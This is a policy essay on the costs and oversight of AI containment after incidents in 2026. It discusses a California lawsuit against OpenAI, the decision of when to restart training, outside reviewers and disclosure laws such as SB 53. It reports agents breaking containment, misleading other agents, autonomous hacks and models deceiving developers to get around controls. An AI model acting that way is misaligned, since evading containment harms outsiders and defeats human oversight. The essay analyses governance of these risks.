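Courts can make a lab pay for some of the harm when containment fails. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that misled other agents. It also records the internet access in May and the alert in June, so both sides can find support in it. California would presumably stress how many warnings there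 were, and OpenAI that nobody had seen a group of agents act like this before.

The suit could change how labs behave whatever its outcome. A company that expects to pay for damage to outsiders has a stronger reason to contain its models. It also has a reason to publish less, since a candid account of what went wrong may help the next plaintiff. California's evidence law reduces this legal risk a little, because plaintiffs generally can't use later repairs, such as stronger sandboxes, to prove that a defendant was negligent. The rule gives much less protection to a timeline of missed warnings.

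### Who decides when to restart

After each failure, the lab that lost control of its agents also decided when to resume. Zinner asks whether the lab alone should make that decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

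Suppose, using invented figures, that each day of delay costs a lab $10 million, and that a failure after the restart would cost the lab $140 million and outsiders $1 billion. One more day of testing lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point. That day saves the lab an expected $1.4 million, less than the $10 million it costs, so the lab restarts. Counting outsiders' losses, the day saves an expected $11.4 million, so it would be better to wait. The lab could make this choice while being honest about the risk, because outsiders would bear most of the loss. Lawsuits would shift some of that loss to the lab only if the injured parties could prove their case and recover the money.

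The safety documentation that OpenAI said in September "should be required" would make the process more formal. That wording doesn't specify who would require the documentation or who would judge whether it was good enough. If the managers who want the run to continue also approve the documentation, it may improve their reasoning without changing their incentives.

On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI may have known of the vulnerabilities earlier, and the groups' review looked back at the summer and was never meant to approve the restart. But the timing shows that OpenAI did not need a favourable outside report before resuming training.

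The labs' best reply is that outside reviewers are slow. A reviewer who has never seen a research cluster needs weeks to understand it, and if approval had taken 30 days after the repairs, OpenAI's eleven-day pause in the autumn would have lasted 41 days. Reviewers could avoid most of that delay by working inside the lab all year, because they would know the system before anything went wrong. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows this kind of work for a few months at most, unless the two sides extend it again. Reviewers inside the lab would also become familiar with the people they were judging, a known problem with resident inspectors in other industries.

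### How far to trust the labs' own accounts

OpenAI has reasons both to exaggerate its sacrifice and to play it down. A large sacrifice looks responsible to regulators and critics, but it makes the company look to customers and investors as if it is falling behind. The phrase "great cost and delays" comes from a post explaining why the public should have confidence in OpenAI's new safeguards. It may overstate what containment took, because it covers engineering work that the company would partly have needed anyway to keep intruders out.

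The best-known figure, the two-week pause, probably understates the research time lost. OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models "intended for deployment". The research model behind the July incident was not intended for release, so the two weeks don't include its shutdown. OpenAI may have lost months of research by shutting that model down, or almost none if the company was about to retire it anyway.

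Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) is harsher and accuses the frontier labs of "paying lip service" to a coordinated slowdown while they go on training and deploying models. That criticism is fair if a slowdown means that the whole field gets slower. It is less fair as a description of containment, because a lab can accept all the research delay that containment causes and still release models on time, as OpenAI did in the autumn.

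Some statements deserve more trust because they would be awkward to invent. These include start and end dates, which hundreds of employees know to be right or wrong, and conditions tied to results. Axios reports that each product team Anthropic moved to security work had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old job. About 150 engineers were involved, so each week they stayed used about three years of one person's working time. An open-ended commitment like that is more convincing than an adjective describing the effort, but outsiders can't calculate the total without knowing how long the reassignments lasted.

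### What disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Developers may omit trade secrets and details that would weaken security from the documents they publish.

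The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun to happen. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue over whether the July incident qualifies. The agents' evaluation was designed to elicit attacks on test software rather than deception, but OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. Much of what the public knows about the incident may therefore come from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures.

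OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company interprets its duties under California law and the EU's AI Act. The framework covers models deployed outside the company and, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight, "in some cases internally." A research model that OpenAI never plans to release is covered only in those internal cases, if at all. Similarly, the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, when most evaluation containment is needed.

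Both laws address risk, but neither requires a lab to report how much research it gives up to reduce that risk. A company can comply fully without publishing how long a pause lasted, what share of its computing power goes to monitoring, how long an abandoned run had been going or how many experiments its researchers dropped. Legislators had no obvious reason to require these figures, since slower research harms the lab and not the public. But regulators will need them if a company ever claims that a proposed safety rule would be too burdensome. The figures would fit in OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk, which already has a section on incident response and disclosure.
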